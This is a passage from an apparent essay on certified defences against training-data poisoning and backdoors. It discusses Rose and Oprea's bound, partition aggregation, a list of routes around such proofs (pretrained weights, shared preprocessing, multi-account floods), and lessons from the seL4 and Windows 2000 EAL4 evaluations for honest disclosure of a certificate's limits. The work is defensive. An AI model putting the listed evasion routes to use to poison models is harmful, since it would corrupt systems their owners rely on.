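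τ = Σ P(*s*) × (2Φ(ε√*s* / 2σ) − 1)

Here P(*s*) is the probability that a bag contains *s* changed images, and the sum runs over every possible *s*. If the attacker can also move the test image by a distance *t*, then ε√*s* becomes √(ε²*s* + *t*²). For this one prediction, the formula certifies every row below:

| Training images changed | How far each may move | Labels | How far the test image may move |
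|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | Any distance | May change | 0 |
| About 350 | 2 | Fixed | 0 |
| About 500 | 1 | Fixed | 0 |
| About 1,060 | 0.5 | Fixed | 0 |
| About 190 | 0.5 | Fixed | 0.5 |

A seller could truthfully advertise this prediction as certified against 1,060 poisoned images or against 190. The example simplifies the method. Rose and Oprea use a sharper calculation that can certify more, and they have to estimate the vote shares by sampling, with a 0.1% chance of error.

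The experiments show the same pattern. On handwritten digits, the defence tolerated far more poisoned images when each could move by at most 1, but this advantage had almost disappeared at a distance of 2. The backdoor tests used a classifier that tells 1s from 7s and let the attacker move both the training images and the test image by up to 1. With 2% of the training images changed, the classifier kept a certified accuracy above 45%. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags, could certify nothing useful when 0.5% were changed.

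Rose and Oprea also restate earlier certificates in terms of their four limits, which makes the differences easy to see:

| Certificate | Samples changed | Change to each sample's features | Change to its label | Change to the test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags without noise | Limited | Any | Any | None |
| Rosenfeld's label noise | Limited | None | Any | None |
| BagFlip, which flips features at random | Limited | Limited number of features | Limited | Limited |

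RAB does not fit this format, because it limits the total distance that the training images can be moved, and the attacker can spread that distance over every image. Partition aggregation fits only partly, because it covers insertions and deletions, which the four limits do not describe. A seller who used this format would need a fifth entry to say whether the attacker may insert, delete or only replace samples.

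### Routes around the proof

The four limits describe the attacks a proof covers. The buyer also needs to know the main ways around it:

- **Training code and settings.** Someone who can edit the training script or the learning rate can alter every model at once. None of the certificates described so far covers this, and Sosnin and colleagues rule it out in a numbered assumption.
- **Data order.** Partition aggregation covers reordered samples, whereas Sosnin and colleagues assume a fixed order.
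- **Pretrained weights.** Ghitu and Wicker's language-model certificates leave this route open. Training each model from scratch on its own part closes it.
- **Shared preprocessing.** Scaling constants and filters that compare samples are safe only if the team applies them separately within each part.
- **Test-time inputs.** Rose and Oprea's certificate covers small alterations to the message or picture, as do certificates for (*R*, ρ)-robustness.
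- **Uncertified inputs.** If the vote is close, the budget may be zero. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on average loss takes in such inputs but protects no particular one.
- **Many samples from one source.** One person with many accounts, or one large website, can exceed a budget that counts samples. Wang and Feizi's time limits cover a flood of samples if it is recent or short.

A defender can also address the last problem by changing the unit that the certificate counts. In partition aggregation, the hash function may use anything that belongs to the sample, so an email provider could hash the name of the account that sent each report. All of an account's reports would then go into the same part, and a budget of 45 would mean 45 accounts, however many reports each one made. The parts would be less equal in size, and the provider would still have to stop one person from opening 46 accounts.

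### An illustrative statement

A seller could fit the main points on half a page. The example below is for an imaginary product, a photograph classifier built with Levine and Feizi's method and 250 parts. The vote count is invented, but the accuracy and the median budget are Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The classifier would have given this photograph the same label if someone had made up to 45 changes to its 50,000 training images. The label may still be wrong. With no attack, the classifier gets 56% of test photographs right. |
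| Budget and unit | 45 changes, from a vote of 160 to 70. Inserting or deleting an image counts as one change. Editing an image or its label counts as two. |
| Inputs covered | This photograph only. Each photograph has its own budget, which may be zero. For half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the label is right and the budget is at least five. Results on other photographs may differ. |
| Assumptions | The part an image joins depends on that image alone. Each model starts from scratch and learns from one part. Identical data always produces an identical model. |
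| Not covered | Anything except inserting, deleting or editing training images. Examples are changes to the training code, the settings, the finished models or the photograph itself. |
| What voids it | Sharing pretrained weights, scaling constants or a data filter between parts. Replacing any of the 250 models without counting the votes again. Quoting a budget from before the last retraining. |

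The seller would have to add, from its own records, how many training images an outsider could have changed, for example by stating that no contributor supplied more than ten. It might publish most of the statement but show the budget for each photograph only to the buyer's staff, since Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model.

### Whether a list can be complete

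A critic could object that nobody can list every way to attack a system, so any list of exclusions will give false comfort about whatever it omits. The developers of seL4 have dealt with a version of this problem. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and it has a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Klein et al. (2009) assume that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct, and write that "we prove everything else". A version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM*, *seL4*, states most of these assumptions in its abstract, while several papers on poisoning leave comparable restrictions out of theirs.

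The seL4 project's website briefly explains each assumption. For example, the proof assumes that the kernel's roughly 340 lines of ARM assembly code, which mainly enter and leave the kernel and control hardware directly, are correct. *What the Proofs Assume* argues that an exhaustive list of assumptions greatly reduces the work of trusting a system, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. For partition aggregation, those pieces would include the hash function, the code that sends each sample to its part and the code that counts the votes.

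The developers use proof software to keep the list exhaustive. A post on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains that they write down the kernel's entry points once by hand. The whole proof then fails if any function that those entry points call has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption.

A team using partition aggregation could borrow the idea by training each model in a sealed environment that contains only the code, the random seed and that model's part of the data. If the code tried to read a shared scaling constant or a pretrained model, the run would fail, and the team would have to remove or declare the dependency.

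Such checks work only inside the system. The brief assumption that the hardware works correctly covers a great deal of engineering. The seL4 developers also acknowledge that not every property holds on every platform and configuration, and that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

The objection is correct that a list of exclusions will always leave something out, but a seller can avoid most of the problem by stating what the certificate covers and treating everything else as excluded. For example, the certificate could say "This covers inserting, deleting or editing training images, and nothing else." Examples of exclusions, such as pretrained weights and altered inputs, are still worth including, because most buyers would not think of pretrained weights unprompted.

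### The Windows 2000 evaluation

Even a complete statement of a certificate's limits is of little use if nobody reads it. Computer security has a well-known example. Independent evaluators use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to check the security of software and other products. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro explains that each result has a protection profile, which lists security requirements, and an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). The level runs from 1 to 7 and expresses how confident a customer can be that the product meets those requirements, so it is useless without the profile. Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor who gets an EAL4 rating for software that very reliably paints it red.

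In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. The profile behind this rating assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". According to the profile, it was not meant for protection against determined attempts by "hostile and well funded attackers". Shapiro took this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email, or install software from any developer the customer didn't trust completely. He added that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't require examining the software itself, and compared it to an audit that checks whether the paperwork is there but not whether the numbers are right.

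Shapiro had a competing interest, since he was developing a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. But he conceded that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, and that commercial systems such as Linux were no better.

These limits were public, but the publicity did not emphasise them. The press release's headline was "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation for the Broadest Set of Real-World Scenarios", as quoted in the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Miller, 2002). Windows 2000 had received EAL4, and the scale has three levels above that. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported that Microsoft had "heavily touted" the certification. When later versions of Windows received the same level, the full title of a Microsoft blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common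 Criteria EAL4*, called it a measure of how secure they were. An EAL measures how carefully evaluators checked a product against its requirements, and the requirements may be weak. Microsoft's *Overview* of the Windows 2000 certification does describe independent evaluation as one part of security, alongside good code, testing and patches.

Even people who looked up the profile could be reassured, because it also describes an environment with a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), replying in the same thread, called the word "moderate" very unfortunate and blamed "grade inflation". He thought people in the Common Criteria community slightly exaggerated how effective each level was because they worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult. The word "general" in papers on poisoning could also give readers false reassurance.

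The certification also covered only specific versions of the software. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. A customer who installed a later security patch was no longer running exactly what the evaluators had assessed. Similarly, a spam filter's budgets no longer apply once it retrains.

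None of these sources measured what customers believed. Shapiro says many people wrote to ask him what the certification meant, and the blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) complains that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. This is weak evidence of misreading, but it supports the objection that few people read the limits. The grade was in the headline, while the limits were on page 9 of a separate document.

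Shapiro writes the result as "CAPP/EAL4", attaching the profile's abbreviated name to the level so that anyone quoting the level also quotes the profile. Sellers could do the same for poisoning by writing "certified against 45 insertions" instead of "certified".

### Labels that describe consequences

A short label might reach people who won't read a half-page statement. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to explain which risks differential privacy removes. They interviewed 24 people about a charity that collects medical records. Each person saw an explanation of either the local or the central version of differential privacy, in the form of metaphors, diagrams or labels modelled on food nutrition tables. The labels listed who might want to see a patient's records, such as hackers, employees or police with a court order, and showed which of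 them the protection would stop.

The diagrams did worst. Five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing. Each diagram had a line representing the privacy barrier. In the central version, the hackers were on the same side of the line as the stored records, yet two of the four people who saw that version said the barrier would keep hackers out. So people can misread a limit even when a diagram shows it.

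The labels were better received, though early versions also caused confusion. Some people associated the padlock icons with encryption, and one pointed out that records aren't completely locked if published reports include some information from them. Smart and colleagues replaced the padlocks with arrows showing who could access the data. They also note that Google Chrome had moved away from the padlock for secure connections because some users thought it meant the website itself was safe. The word "certified" could similarly lead people to think that a model itself is safe.

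Smart and colleagues then surveyed 698 people and found that labels of this kind were a promising way to give people accurate expectations. Explaining only how the technique worked was not enough, but labels that also briefly explained this led to greater trust.

A similar label for the imaginary photograph classifier might look like this:

| Who wants to change the answer | Without the certificate | With the certificate |
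|---|---|---|
| Someone who adds up to 45 images to the training data | Might succeed | Cannot succeed |
| Someone who adds more than 45 | Might succeed | Might succeed |
| Someone who alters the photograph itself | Might succeed | Might succeed |
| An employee who can edit the training code | Might succeed | Might succeed |

A buyer can see in a few seconds that the certificate changes only the first row. Nobody has tested such a label on the people who buy or run machine-learning systems, though, and the survey covers only people who read one. Its participants had to answer a question about the scenario correctly before they could continue, whereas a real customer can skip the label. Smart and colleagues report that the privacy labels in Apple's app store are not always easy to find and can be misleading or inaccurate. A seller would need to put the label next to the claim it qualifies,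 and someone other than the seller would need to check it.

### Disclosure as a disclaimer

A seller could also state the limits mainly to protect itself. After an attack through pretrained weights, it could point to the line that excluded them and blame the customer. Cullen and colleagues report a related worry about differential privacy. Stronger privacy makes the data less useful, so a company has a reason to be vague about how much privacy it provides, and the guarantee can become little more than advertising.

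The Windows 2000 case partly fits this worry. The profile contained a clear warning, and people still promoted the grade. But nothing in these accounts shows Microsoft using the warning to escape blame.

The seL4 developers, by contrast, thoroughly review by hand the low-level parts that their proof leaves out, such as the assembly and boot code. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but they now use an automatic tool to verify the compiled kernel, at least for moderate levels of optimisation, so users don't have to trust the compiler or the linker.

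A seller of a certified classifier could show the same good faith by naming who is responsible for each exclusion. The seller might check where any pretrained weights came from, while the customer screens incoming photographs. The bank did this when it assigned each row of its safety case to security staff, auditors or engineers. If nobody is named for an exclusion, the buyer can see that before signing the contract.

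### What researchers gain from candour

Most poisoning certificates still come from research papers, and researchers have little to gain from publicizing the limits of their certificates. Cullen and colleagues note that publishing conventions reward improvements on the state of the art. A researcher who writes "nine insertions" in an abstract may look less impressive than one who writes "general poisoning attacks", though Levine and Feizi used both phrases.

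The seL4 project suggests that developers can benefit from stating their assumptions openly. Its developers insist that assumptions "are not limitations or problems" and say human reviewers should concentrate on them. Publishing their assumption about the compiler also gave them an obvious problem to solve next. Cullen and colleagues describe something similar in differential privacy, where considering how people would use the systems led researchers to study rounding errors and other new kinds of attack.

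But the seL4 developers had a working product whose users needed to know exactly what to trust. A researcher publishing a conference paper about CIFAR-10 has no such users, and a seller may, as Microsoft did, have a grade that is easier to promote than its list of requirements. The precedents therefore support this objection for anyone who has to disclose limits while competitors stay vague.

Shared rules would remove that disadvantage. Cullen and colleagues cite two examples to follow. One is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, in which every entrant uses the same code base and computing environment. The other is OpenDP, a library of differential privacy tools whose maintainers check both the code and the proofs. Organisers of a similar competition for poisoning certificates could require every entrant to report the permitted changes, the four limits, the unit and the assumptions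 on the same form. A budget of 392 label flips and a budget of nine insertions would then appear in different columns, so nobody would rank one above the other by mistake.
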